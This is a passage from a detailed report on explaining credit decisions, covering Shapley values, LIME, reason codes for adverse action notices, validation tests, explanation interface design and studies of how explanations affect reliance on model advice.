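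Splitting an interaction's effect between features can also keep an important factor off the notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units to each feature in the interacting pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, correcting it would remove 4 units, more than correcting either listed feature, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

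Ranking features by how the result changes when the lender corrects each one alone would solve this problem, but it can miss features whose effects overlap. Suppose a model applies a single penalty if either of two features is bad, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method would assign no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to justify how those values divide joint effects, but they don't propose another rule.

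### Versions for different models

Much of the software for estimating Shapley values is called SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. Its versions differ in what they substitute for a feature they leave out. An *observational* version uses values typical of people who share the applicant's other features. It can attribute part of the decision to a feature the model never uses, because that feature tends to accompany one the model does use. An *interventional* version draws values from the reference population regardless of the applicant's other features, so a feature the model does not use gets zero. Regulation B requires the reasons given to be factors the lender actually scored, which favours the interventional version.

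Lenders often use interventional Tree SHAP for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. FinRegLab reports research suggesting that this version is more accurate than the faster default. A lender also has to check whom the software compares applicants with, because many SHAP tools use a random sample of the data used to build the model. To explain why someone wasn't approved, the lender may need to compare them with approved applicants instead.

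Neural networks are usually smooth, meaning that a small change in a feature produces a small change in the output. *Integrated Gradients* relies on this. It moves in a straight line from the reference values to the applicant's and measures at each step how steeply the output changes with each feature. A feature's contribution is the total change in its value multiplied by the average of these slopes along the line.

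Suppose A and B both run from 0 to 1 and the output is 10A + 30AB, which gives the same 0, 10, 0 and 40 as before. As both features rise together, the slope for A climbs from 10 to 40 and averages 25, while the slope for B climbs from 0 to 30 and averages 15. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same values as Shapley here, but the two methods can differ. If the output were 10A + 30AB², the four results and the Shapley values would stay the same, but Integrated Gradients would give each feature 20 because the slopes between the end points are different.

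The method is sensitive to the choice of reference, and its straight line can pass through combinations of values that no real applicant has. It also doesn't suit ordinary decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and is flat in between.

Features that carry much the same information also cause problems for Shapley values. Suppose a missed payment and a short history together add 60 points of risk, and neither adds anything alone. Each is credited with 30 points. If the lender then adds a second feature that records the same missed payment, and either record combined with a short history adds the 60 points, the short history's share rises to 40. Each record gets 10, so the missed payment's total share falls from 30 points to 20.

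*Owen values* deal with this by averaging only over orders that keep related features together. The short history then gets 30 and the two records get 15 each. FinRegLab reports that some lenders have begun using Owen values for this reason. Sudjianto and Burakov caution that the Shapley value of a group can differ from the sum of its members' values. This matters to any lender that merges several features into one reason.

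### LIME and counterfactual search

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, answers a narrower question: how does the model behave close to this applicant? The program creates many slightly altered copies of her application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like her. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises:

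Σ w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + complexity(g)

Here z is an altered copy, w(z) is its closeness to the applicant, and f is the lender's model. The last term penalizes using too many features. The weights in g become the explanation.

A model's behaviour near an applicant may reveal little about why she scored lower than people who passed. Suppose a model subtracts 1 point per percentage point of credit in use up to 70%, and nothing more above that. For an applicant at 80%, small changes in credit use don't affect the score, so LIME with a small neighbourhood would show no effect from credit use. But compared with approved borrowers at 25%, her credit use lowers her score by 45 points. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for adverse action notices because a refused applicant and the approved reference can be far apart.

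Counterfactual search finds the smallest change to an applicant's features that would let her pass and that she could achieve. For example, an applicant who is 30 points short on the second lender's scorecard could pass by cutting her credit use from 80% to 50%, by having no missed payment, or by waiting 15 years. Which change is smallest depends on how the lender compares percentage points with payments and years. The requirement that she can achieve the change matters more here, because she can't undo a genuine missed payment and a 15-year wait is impractical.

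The search is hard when a model has hundreds of features. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) asked companies that sell explanation software to find changes that would get refused applicants approved within a year. One company took the features that could change within a year, chose the four with the largest Shapley values, and adjusted them in equal steps until the applicant passed. Another looked for the cluster of approved people whose records seemed most attainable for the refused applicant. Two used formal optimisation, including a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidate solutions found so far.

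The suggested changes were often too small to reverse a refusal by a complex model, unless the researchers allowed many changes or impractically large ones. Changing one feature can also change others in ways the search misses. For example, if an applicant is advised to pay down her credit cards and uses a personal loan to do it, she gains less than calculated because she has taken on new debt.

### Why lenders stopped explaining a stand-in

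Some lenders used to train a second, simpler model to imitate the original, then take the reasons from the simpler model. FinRegLab's 2026 framework advises against this for adverse action notices, because the simpler model can't accurately measure how much each feature matters in the original.

A stand-in model can make nearly the same decisions as the original for different reasons. People who miss payments tend to use much of their available credit, so a stand-in that relies on credit use could make the same decision about most applicants as a network that relies on missed payments. The lender would then tell some people that their credit use was the problem when it had barely affected the network's decision. Those reasons would not be accurate under Regulation B, because the lender scored applicants with the network.

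The advice comes from practitioners and doesn't bind lenders, but the reasoning follows from the regulation. That reasoning also casts doubt on LIME, which builds a small model for each applicant to approximate the lender's model. LIME's approximation only has to be accurate for similar applicants, so it has a better chance than one that imitates the whole model. Researchers can measure whether it is accurate enough.

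### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school ran the largest public test of these tools on US credit data, publishing the first results in April 2022 and an update in July 2023. They used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build several models, from a *logistic regression*, the method behind many traditional scorecards, to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of features. They selected 3,000 people whom the boosted-tree model had given more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies and four open-source tools then identified four features behind each refusal.

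Blattner and colleagues had no list of true reasons to check the tools' answers against, so they devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other people who closely matched the refused applicant on the four named features. If those features caused the refusal, the model should have refused most of these people too. In the second, they altered the four features, favourably where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared each tool's four features with four picked at random.

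| Test | Tools using signed Shapley values | LIME tools | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: lookalikes approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants approved after the changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: lookalikes approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic regression: applicants approved after the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

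On complex models, LIME did little better than chance. After the researchers altered the features LIME had named, the average predicted risk rose slightly. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where a simple weighted sum is close to how the model works, and it beat the Shapley tools on the second test on that model. LIME's poor results therefore come from using it on models it can't approximate.

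How the tools ranked features also made a large difference. The successful Shapley tools ranked them by signed value, so they picked the features that had raised the applicant's risk the most. Other tools ranked by absolute value, so they could name a feature that had lowered that risk. With the worst of these tools, the model had approved 24% of the lookalikes. Two lenders could therefore both claim to use Shapley values and send out notices of very different quality.

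Changing the features named by even the best tool led to approval for only 15% of applicants under complex models. This doesn't make the tool's reasons wrong, because many of the applicants were far from approval and a model with hundreds of features depends only a little on any four. The researchers also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. Changing the named features reduced the risk by more than changing the correlated ones for every signed Shapley tool, but only a little over half the time for LIME.

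The results don't transfer directly to a lender's finished notices. The data supplier required the researchers to hide feature names from the companies, so nobody could test how the tools' output would read as reasons. The models had also been tested much less than a bank would test its own. FinRegLab's later policy paper, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), stressed that no technique or tool had been best at every regulatory task.

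### Disagreement and instability

Two good tools can still give an applicant different reasons. In the Stanford study, pairs of tools using signed Shapley values agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four features for the logistic regression and 1.8 for complex models. For pairs of LIME tools, the averages were 1.1 and 0.3. Some of the disagreement was between features that mean nearly the same thing, such as a rise in all balances and a rise in store card balances. When the researchers merged features into broader categories, agreement between signed Shapley tools on complex models rose to about 2.3 out of four.

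The same tool can also give different reasons for the same decision. LIME's results can change considerably with the number of altered copies and the rule for measuring closeness. Most SHAP software estimates values from samples when a model is large, and FinRegLab cautions that too small a sample makes those values noisy. A validator can easily check for this by running the tool several times on the same applicants with different random samples. If the top reason keeps changing, the lender needs a larger sample or another method.

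Correlated features are a harder problem, because most methods test the model on combinations of values that no real person could have. Swapping in an approved borrower's credit use while keeping the applicant's balance and limit produces an inconsistent record, and the model's output for it may be meaningless. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by swapping balance, limit and credit use as a block. This makes the explanation less specific, because the block's value doesn't show which of the three features counted against the applicant.

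FinRegLab's 2026 framework suggests a check that lenders can run on their notices. For each reason, the lender replaces all the related features with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, then recalculates the score. The score should improve, and the reason should drop down the list. The lender then does the same with lower-ranked reasons to see whether any improves the score more.

A correct Shapley calculation can fail this last step. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, resetting missed payments, which were on the notice, lowers the risk by 3 units, but resetting credit use, which was not on it, lowers the risk by 4. The failure would reveal an interaction that the lender ought to know about.

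Measures of faithfulness can also contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three published measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their credit example, one notice names missed payments and inquiries, and another names missed payments and credit use. A *sufficiency* test keeps the applicant's values for the named features and resets everything else. The first notice accounts for 5.5 of the 9.5 units of risk and the second for only 3, so the first ranks higher. A *comprehensiveness* test resets the named features and keeps everything else. The risk falls by 5.5 units for the first notice and 7 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

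Comprehensiveness seems the better guide for a notice that should help people find errors, because it measures what would happen if the named features were corrected. As described earlier, though, it can overlook a penalty with two sufficient causes. A validator who reports that an explanation is "faithful" should therefore name the measure used, and choose it before seeing which tool scores best on it.

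### Manipulation

A lender could use this freedom to hide its real reasons. To keep credit use off its notices, for example, it could compare applicants with a group that used just as much credit. The contribution of credit use would then shrink to almost nothing, as it did for Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant, even though every calculation was correct. The best protection is for the lender to fix its reference population and method in advance, and for the validator to recalculate a sample of notices with another reasonable choice.

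A dishonest developer could also fool LIME and most Shapley methods, because they run the model on artificial applicants, many of whom look unlike real ones. A program that recognised the artificial applicants could apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory one to real people, and the explanations would describe the harmless rule. The lookalike test from the Stanford study is harder to fool because it uses only real applicants. If the named features had little to do with the refusals, the test would find that the model had approved many people who shared them.

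## How do calculated reasons become a message people can use?

A correct feature attribution can still make a poor notice. FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes an applicant who has fallen behind on her credit card payments, exceeded her card limits and gone bankrupt within the last five years. The lender compares her with approved borrowers and uses Shapley values to divide the gap between her score and theirs among the features.

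| Feature | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 |
| Late payments on store cards, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 |
| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 |
| Late payments on store cards, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 |
| Share of card limits in use today | 101% | 0.10 |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 1 | 0.10 |
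| Average share of card limits in use, last six months | 99% | 0.10 |

A notice has room for four or five reasons. If the lender copied the top four rows, every reason would be about late card payments, and the applicant would learn nothing about her other problems. The rows also overlap, since a payment she missed last week presumably counts in both the 30-day and the 90-day figures.

If the lender adds up related contributions, late card payments come to 0.7, credit use to 0.2, and unsecured debt and bankruptcy to 0.1 each. The model and the calculation haven't changed, but a notice with four reasons now covers everything in the table.

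### Grouping features into reason codes

A lender groups features the same way for every applicant by drawing up a list of *reason codes*, standard phrases that each cover one or more features. A feature should almost always belong to only one code, because otherwise the lender would count its contribution twice.

FinRegLab suggests starting with how the developers built the features. If they turned a year of card balances into an average, a maximum and a minimum, all three can go under "high credit card balances". Some lenders then look for features that rise and fall together, but FinRegLab warns that correlation alone doesn't justify merging them. For instance, people who miss payments tend to use more of their credit, but an applicant told about only one of these would not know to check the other.

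Most lenders calculate a contribution for each feature, then add up the contributions in each group. Shapley values can be added this way, although, as Sudjianto and Burakov warn, a group's own Shapley value can differ from the sum. Figures from other methods may be meaningless when added.

Adding up the contributions of features that share a reason code can also hide a reason. Suppose an applicant's card balances have jumped recently, which contributes 0.30 to her refusal, while her low balances in earlier years count in her favour by 0.25. If both features share a code, the code totals 0.05 and probably drops off the notice, even though the recent jump counted heavily against her. A validator can look for such cases by listing the codes in which large contributions cancel out.

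A reason that cites a ratio, such as "unacceptable debt-to-income ratio", doesn't tell an applicant whether her debts are too high or her income is too low. The two figures may also come from different places, such as a credit bureau and a bank statement, so she wouldn't know where to report an error. FinRegLab suggests naming the figure that hurt her application most. Some lenders avoid the problem by keeping such ratios out of their models.

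### How specific should a reason be?

The level of detail in a lender's reason codes affects which reasons fit on the notice. If FinRegLab's lender had separate codes for bank cards and store cards, each would total 0.35. Credit use would come third with 0.2, and unsecured debt and bankruptcy would tie for fourth and last place, so the applicant might never learn that her bankruptcy counted.

More detailed reasons make errors easier to spot. An applicant who reads "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" and has never missed a mortgage payment knows that something is wrong. But FinRegLab points out that the same phrase could mislead someone who has fallen behind. She might put her mortgage ahead of her other debts, even though serious arrears on any of them would have hurt her score about as much. Some lenders therefore prefer the broader phrase "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

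A lender could avoid this choice by giving the general reason and then listing the late payments behind it, with the account and date of each. The applicant could then see which habit to change and check the list for mistakes.

Lenders can more easily rule out wording that is very vague or very technical. "Poor credit history" is too vague to help anyone with a long credit record, and "Score component PQR below threshold" means nothing outside the lender. FinRegLab reports that some lenders now replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit." Lenders have little guidance on wording between the extremes. Regulation B's list of sample reasons is short and decades old. Some lenders have asked the CFPB to extend it, while others worry that a longer official list would discourage the use of new kinds of data. Few lenders test their wording on customers.

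### When "too high" is wrong

"Number of credit lines" is a lawful reason, but it doesn't tell an applicant whether she has too many or too few. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say which, but a lender that does has to get it right for that applicant.

Turning a calculated reason into a message is difficult when both high and low values raise the risk. Credit models often rate people who use a moderate share of their credit as the safest. Suppose using 20% adds nothing to an applicant's risk, using 90% adds 0.3, and using 2% adds 0.1. If the lender ties the phrase "credit usage too high" to this feature, it will send that phrase to someone using 2%. The reason would be false, and she might respond by using her cards even less.

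Lenders can look for this pattern with a *partial dependence plot*, which shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. The average can hide applicants whose predictions move in the opposite direction, so some lenders also use *individual conditional expectation* plots, which show a separate line for each applicant.

A lender that finds such a feature has several options. It can write two phrases and choose between them based on where the applicant falls, but it must check carefully that each person gets the right one. It can build separate features for having no balance and having a high one. It can impose a monotonic constraint, so that more credit use can only lower the score, but this makes the model less accurate if very low use really is risky. Or it can leave the direction out of the message, which is safe but less helpful.

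Interactions between features make even the two-phrase solution unreliable. A large amount of available credit might count against an applicant only if she is also using most of it. A lender could check whether a higher value helps or hurts each applicant by rerunning the model with her value slightly raised and then slightly lowered.

### Testing the finished reasons

In FinRegLab's replacement test, the lender swaps in a strong applicant's figures and recalculates the score. This checks the grouping as well as the attribution. For example, if the strong applicant has no late card payments, the lender copies that person's four late-payment figures into the record of the applicant in the table.

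| Reason | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Late card payments | 0.70 | 0 |
| Credit use | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured debt | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The applicant's predicted risk falls and late payments disappear from the list, so that reason passes the test. The other contributions rise slightly, which could not happen if the model simply added up separate effects. The lender repeats the test with several good applicants and averages the improvement. It does the same for each reason and for a large sample of refusals.

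FinRegLab acknowledges that the test can't establish the true reasons, partly because features in different groups may still be related. For example, the altered record describes someone who has paid every card on time for 90 days but is over her limits and recently went bankrupt. The lender may have few real applicants like her, so the model's prediction for her may be unreliable.

The test also can't detect when a reason gives the wrong direction. If the lender replaces the 2% user's figure with a good applicant's 20%, her score improves and the reason drops down the list, so the phrase "credit usage too high" passes even though it is false. Shanklin and colleagues argue that how an explanation should be evaluated depends on what people take it to mean about the model. Because "too high" adds a direction, the phrase needs a further test, such as checking how the score changes when the figure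 is raised and lowered.

Neither test shows whether people understand the words. *Beyond The Black Box*, Yocco's article for designers, suggests asking people to explain the decision in their own words and to show what they would do to get a different result. Both tasks would suit an adverse action notice. The article also suggests asking people how much they trust a recommendation before and after they see the explanation. That is a risky measure of success for a product that depends on trust, because a persuasive but false explanation would also raise trust.

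### Finding out what people ask

Reason codes answer one question, which may not be the one that an applicant or an underwriter has in mind. The *question bank* that Liao and colleagues developed at IBM gives designers a way to find out. Starting from the questions that existing explanation methods could answer, and drawing on earlier lists of user questions, the researchers arrived at six types:

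- How does the system work overall?
- Why did it give this result?
- Why didn't it give a different one?
- What would happen if this input changed?
- What would have to change to get a different result?
- What could change without affecting the result?

They added questions about the training data, the output and the system's performance, which made nine categories.

Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers, asking each to choose a product and list the questions its users had about the AI. The researchers showed cards with their own questions only afterwards, so that the cards wouldn't influence the list. If time allowed, the designers also ranked the cards. Of the 170 user questions collected, 124 fitted the nine categories and 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 led to additions, such as questions about how the system changes over time and what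 its terms mean.

The question "Why this result?" often ranked at the top, and people tended to ask it when a result surprised them. Many wanted to know why they hadn't got the result they expected, which a feature attribution may not answer. One designer described a sales tool that attributed a product's poor prospects to its boot cut but didn't show whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Another worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. A phone call might fix a small problem, but they could do nothing about the weather.

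Questions about changing the inputs ranked low, and the researchers counted only three from users. This doesn't show that applicants don't care about recourse. Few commercial products offered such a feature at the time, and people may not ask for something they have never seen. Liao and colleagues also interviewed designers from a single company instead of users, and many of the products were tools for professionals. A refused applicant has a much stronger reason than a sales analyst to ask how to get a different result. A lender can find out whether its applicants want this information by giving the cards to people it recently turned down.

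### What to show first

Design guidelines generally recommend a short explanation with more detail on request. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of guidelines from the German business software company SAP, defines four levels. Level 0 has no explanation, and level 1 is a label showing that AI produced the result. Level 2 gives the main reasons, usually three to five factors and no more than three short sentences. Level 3 is a full account for experts and auditors, with supporting data and the system's performance. In high-risk cases, users may need to go straight from the label to the full account.

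SAP's guidelines recommend making the short explanation specific, for example by naming the supplier, the price and the 14-day delivery time instead of just mentioning the "best price". One of SAP's own examples is weak by that standard. It tells a rejected job candidate that their experience didn't match the required programming skills, without naming the skills. If it had named Python, a candidate who had used Python for years could have pointed out the mistake.

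Yocco recommends opening with a "because" sentence that gives the most important reason. This suits his example of a music playlist but is not enough for a US credit refusal, where Regulation B requires all the principal reasons. A lender can put the underlying records and the calculation method behind a link, but the reasons belong in the notice.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also recommends layers. Its *Summary of the tasks to undertake* advises organisations to choose which kinds of explanation matter most, and suggests these will usually include the reasons for the decision and who is responsible for it. A team concentrating on the model can easily forget to say who is responsible, but an applicant who wants to object needs the name of a department and a way to reach it.

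### When to leave the explanation out

Some AI features need no explanation. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google's guidebook for AI designers, gives the example of a phone camera that adjusts itself to the light. The camera does what people expect, so a message would only distract them. SAP's *Explainable AI*, an older version of the company's guidelines, gives a more systematic test. Users may not need an explanation if the risk is low and the action is easy to undo, or if they can easily tell whether a suggestion is right. The designer should also check that auditors don't need one.

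A loan applicant can't undo a refusal, and she can't judge the score behind it without knowing what went into it. For software that governments use in criminal sentencing, Google PAIR goes further and considers it reasonable to disclose enough for an outsider to reproduce the result.

Google PAIR also advises against revealing proprietary techniques or private data, but suggests trying a partial explanation before deciding to give none. Companies should not treat this as a general exemption from explaining decisions, because an EU lender can't withhold an explanation from the authorities by calling it a trade secret.

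### How to show uncertainty

Many models produce a number that looks like a measure of confidence, and designers are often tempted to display it. SAP's older guidelines advise against percentages because people interpret them differently. Some users reject a suggestion at 84%, while others accept one at 64%. Designers in the IBM interviews also repeatedly dismissed confidence scores, because users couldn't tell what to do with them.

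Google PAIR describes four ways to show confidence: a category (such as high, medium or low), a short list of alternative answers, a percentage, or a chart with a range. It recommends testing whether any of them improves decisions, and leaving confidence out if none does. Categories work only if each one tells the user what to do. An underwriter can act on "Check income documents before deciding" more easily than on "medium confidence".

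A lender also has to be clear about what is uncertain. If a model gives an applicant a 12% chance of default, that number estimates her risk, not how reliable the estimate is. The model may be very reliable for people with records like hers, or it may have learned from only a handful of them. A reviewer needs to know which of these is true.

Missing information is often easier to explain than a probability. Google PAIR gives the example of a running app that suggests routes after dark. The app should warn users that it has no data on street lighting, so they know to use their own judgement. A credit screen could show the underwriter that the lender hasn't verified the applicant's income, or that the applicant's credit report is six weeks old.

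SAP's older guidelines recommend hiding predictions that are too unreliable. A lender that hides a model's score still has to decide on the application, so it should send the application to an underwriter and explain why the score is missing.

### Two screens for one refusal

The applicant in FinRegLab's example and the underwriter who handles her case need different screens, or in her case perhaps a letter. They might look like this:

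| | Applicant | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| First | The refusal and its four reasons in plain words | Her score, the pass mark and the same four reasons with their contributions |
| On request | The late payments, balances and bankruptcy on record, with the source and date of each | All the features, including those in her favour, and the reference population |
| Uncertainty | Any information the lender could not obtain | Missing or old data, and how reliable the model is for similar applicants |
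| Changing inputs | Changes she could realistically make | Any figure he suspects is wrong |
| Next step | Report an error or ask for a review | Request documents, or accept or override the score and record why |

The applicant's and underwriter's screens should show the same reasons. If the applicant phones to ask about "recent late payments on credit cards", the underwriter needs to see that phrase and the payments behind it. If the underwriter refuses someone who passed on score, the lender can't reconstruct his reasons from the model, so he also needs somewhere to write them down.

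The link for reporting an error works best beside the record it concerns, so that an applicant who sees a late payment she doesn't recognise can dispute it immediately. If the record came from a credit bureau, she has to correct it there, but that does not reverse the lender's decision. The screen should therefore also offer a way for the lender to score her again after the bureau corrects the record. The option to request human review belongs next to the decision, because she may accept every figure and still think the result is wrong.

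SAP recommends letting users override a decision or request a review, and in some cases slowing them down. For instance, medical software might require a doctor to acknowledge a critical risk before continuing. An underwriting screen could prompt the underwriter to open the disputed records before confirming a refusal.

### Letting people change the inputs

A what-if tool lets someone change a figure and see the new result. Yocco recommends one for refused loan applicants, and Google PAIR points out that people experiment with AI systems anyway to find their limits. Such a tool can answer questions the designer didn't anticipate, but each answer also acts as advice, and some of that advice will be bad.

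One of Yocco's sample messages tells an applicant that she would have been approved if her credit score were 50 points higher or her debt-to-income ratio were 10% lower. She can't change her credit score directly, so she still has to work out how to raise it. If her debt-to-income ratio is 40%, "10% lower" could mean 36% or 30%, and 36% may not be enough.

Users can narrow the options by stating what they can't change. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a program that answers questions about a decision and accepts such restrictions. In its demonstration, a user asks how to get credit from an imaginary bank, then adds a constraint that leaves only one option. An applicant who can't work longer hours could rule out that suggestion this way. In some settings, however, the program analyzes a simpler model that imitates the original. A lender using it this way could promise approval to applicants whom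 its real model would reject.

Even advice from the real model goes out of date, because lenders raise their pass marks when the economy worsens and replace their models. An applicant who spends a year paying down her cards may find that the requirements have changed. The tool should show the date of the calculation and describe what would have happened on that date, without guaranteeing the result of the next application.

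### Too much explanation

People may stop reading long explanations, a problem the ICO calls "explanation fatigue". In the IBM interviews, a designer of medical software said that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted. Another feared that a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent" if users saw a rationale they disagreed with.

These are real drawbacks, but a company selling software has its own reasons for wanting a smooth experience. Liao and colleagues note that product teams often worry that users will trust a system too little, and want explanations that increase adoption. SAP advises against listing more than five factors, partly because extra detail prompts more questions and cross-checks. That may be sensible for a tool that ranks suppliers of car lights, but an underwriter about to refuse a loan ought to ask questions, and a cross-check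 may reveal an error. SAP does allow more factors in high-risk cases.

An applicant, by contrast, reads about only one decision and has a strong interest in it. The limit of four or five reasons still makes sense for the notice itself, but it is a poor argument for withholding the underlying records if she asks for them.

### Gaming the rules

The more precisely a company explains its rules, the easier they are to exploit. The danger is greatest in fraud detection, where some of the people who receive explanations are criminals. If a bank stops any payment above $2,000 to a new recipient and its message states that limit, a thief with a stolen password can send $1,900 instead.

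A what-if tool can reveal an unstated rule. Someone who changes one figure at a time and watches the score can work out every weight in a simple scorecard. If the tool shows only "approved" or "refused", a patient user can still find the limits, but it takes longer. The bank can restrict the number of attempts, and for fraud checks it would be wiser not to offer the tool.

The ICO suggests giving different audiences different levels of detail, partly to keep people from gaming a system. The bank could tell the customer, "We stopped this payment because it was unusual for your account," and ask her to confirm it through a separate channel. She can then release a genuine payment without learning the $2,000 limit. If she complains, the fraud analyst, who sees the full rule, can investigate.

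This protection gives the customer a vaguer explanation, which could also hide a mistake or discrimination. Someone independent, such as a validator, therefore needs to check the full reasons behind a sample of blocked payments, including ones that customers never disputed.

Lenders have a weaker case for secrecy, because paying down card balances to raise a score is hardly gaming the system. An applicant who learns that an income of $42,000 would have been enough could lie about her income next time, but the lender can ask for payslips. If income was a principal reason for the denial, the lender can't leave it off the notice to prevent such a lie.

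## Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

In most experiments so far, explanations have made people more willing to accept a model's advice without making them much better at rejecting bad advice. An underwriter, for example, can read a clear list of reasons beside a score and still follow the score when it is wrong. Applicants who are refused a loan, by contrast, may already suspect that the decision is wrong. They need evidence that will persuade the lender to reverse it, which the usual explanations seldom provide.

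### Measuring appropriate reliance

To study how a reviewer uses a model's advice, researchers usually ask him to decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. Suppose an underwriter does this for 200 old applications whose outcomes the lender knows. His first decision matches the model's on 140 of them and differs on 60. Researchers learn how he uses advice mainly from the 60 disagreements.

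In 40 of the 60 cases, the model is right and the underwriter is wrong. He switches to the right answer in 30 of them, so he corrects 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, of his errors. In the other 20 cases, he is right and the model is wrong. He sticks to his answer in 8 of them, so he keeps 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, of his correct answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, calls the first share *relative AI reliance* and the second *relative self-reliance*.

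Neither score is very informative alone. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on errors corrected and 0 on correct answers kept, while someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1. Someone who settles each disagreement with the model by tossing a coin scores about 0.5 on each. In all three cases the scores add up to 1, so a total well above 1 suggests that the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. The underwriter's total is 1.15, only slightly better than switching at random.

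His overall accuracy does not show how often he accepted wrong advice after first answering correctly. He did so in most of the cases where he could have, yet the advice still improved his results by 18 cases out of 200, because he gained 30 correct answers and lost 12. Other common measures have similar gaps. The rate at which people agree with a model does not account for whether the model was right. Some studies count every final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the reviewer had reached the same wrong answer on his own. Trust questionnaires measure how people feel about a system, and people can trust a system greatly just because it tends to agree with them.

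### Early experiments

Two early experiments challenged the assumption that people make better use of a model they can understand. In one, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. They varied the number of features in the model and whether participants could see how it worked. People who saw how a small model worked were better at anticipating its output. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

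Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI alone beat both the person and the two working together. Those benefits are less impressive than they sound, because if a lender's model is right 90% of the time and its underwriter 70%, anything that makes him agree with the model more often will improve his accuracy, even a meaningless explanation. The lender could do better still by using the model alone. Keeping the underwriter improves accuracy only if he and the model together do better than either alone.

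In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, AI advice made people's decisions more accurate, but explaining the advice did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) similarly cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without explanations of the AI's advice. But an average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people corrected more of their own errors when an explanation included examples than when it only listed features. They also kept fewer of their correct answers than people who had no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise (the loss could be anywhere from 1% to 25%), and it was unclear from the data whether the gain outweighed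 the loss.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is an interface feature that makes people stop and think before accepting advice. For example, an underwriting screen could hide the model's score until the underwriter records a decision. Buçinca and colleagues tested such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation.

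They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. A company that chooses its interface by a satisfaction survey could therefore reject the design that helps people catch the most errors. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, so a lender might see little improvement among the staff who most need help.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that helped in their 22 studies. Explanations based on features or examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect overall. But 20 of the studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Experienced underwriters know more and so are better able to challenge a score, but they also have a queue of applications to finish, so both the positive and the null results may be different for them.

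People consider whether thinking a decision through is worth the time. According to the review, they are less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer matters a lot to them. A lender could save the extra step for cases where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, such as scores near the pass mark and refusals. If the step appeared on every routine approval, underwriters would probably learn to click through it.

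It might also help to time explanations according to how much people trust the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing explanations that support the AI's advice only when the user's trust in it is low. The concern is that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logically consistent. An underwriter who is about to dismiss a score might benefit from seeing the reasons for it, while one who already accepts the score might only become more certain. The interface would need a reliable way to detect how much the user trusts the advice.

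### Two experiments with security alerts

Security analysts sort through large numbers of alerts, many of them false alarms. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations about simulated alerts. Half of the 24 participants were security analysts and half were graduate students. Each handled 16 alerts, four with each style. One style, counterfactual explanation, came with sliders that let people change the inputs.

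| | Confidence bar | Two or three sentences | Counterfactual | Bar, with text on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

The confidence bar did worst when it appeared alone, which fits the complaint of IBM's designers that users can't tell what to do with a confidence score. The difference between the two best designs was not statistically significant. With 96 decisions per style, the gap between 65% and 82% is about 17 decisions.

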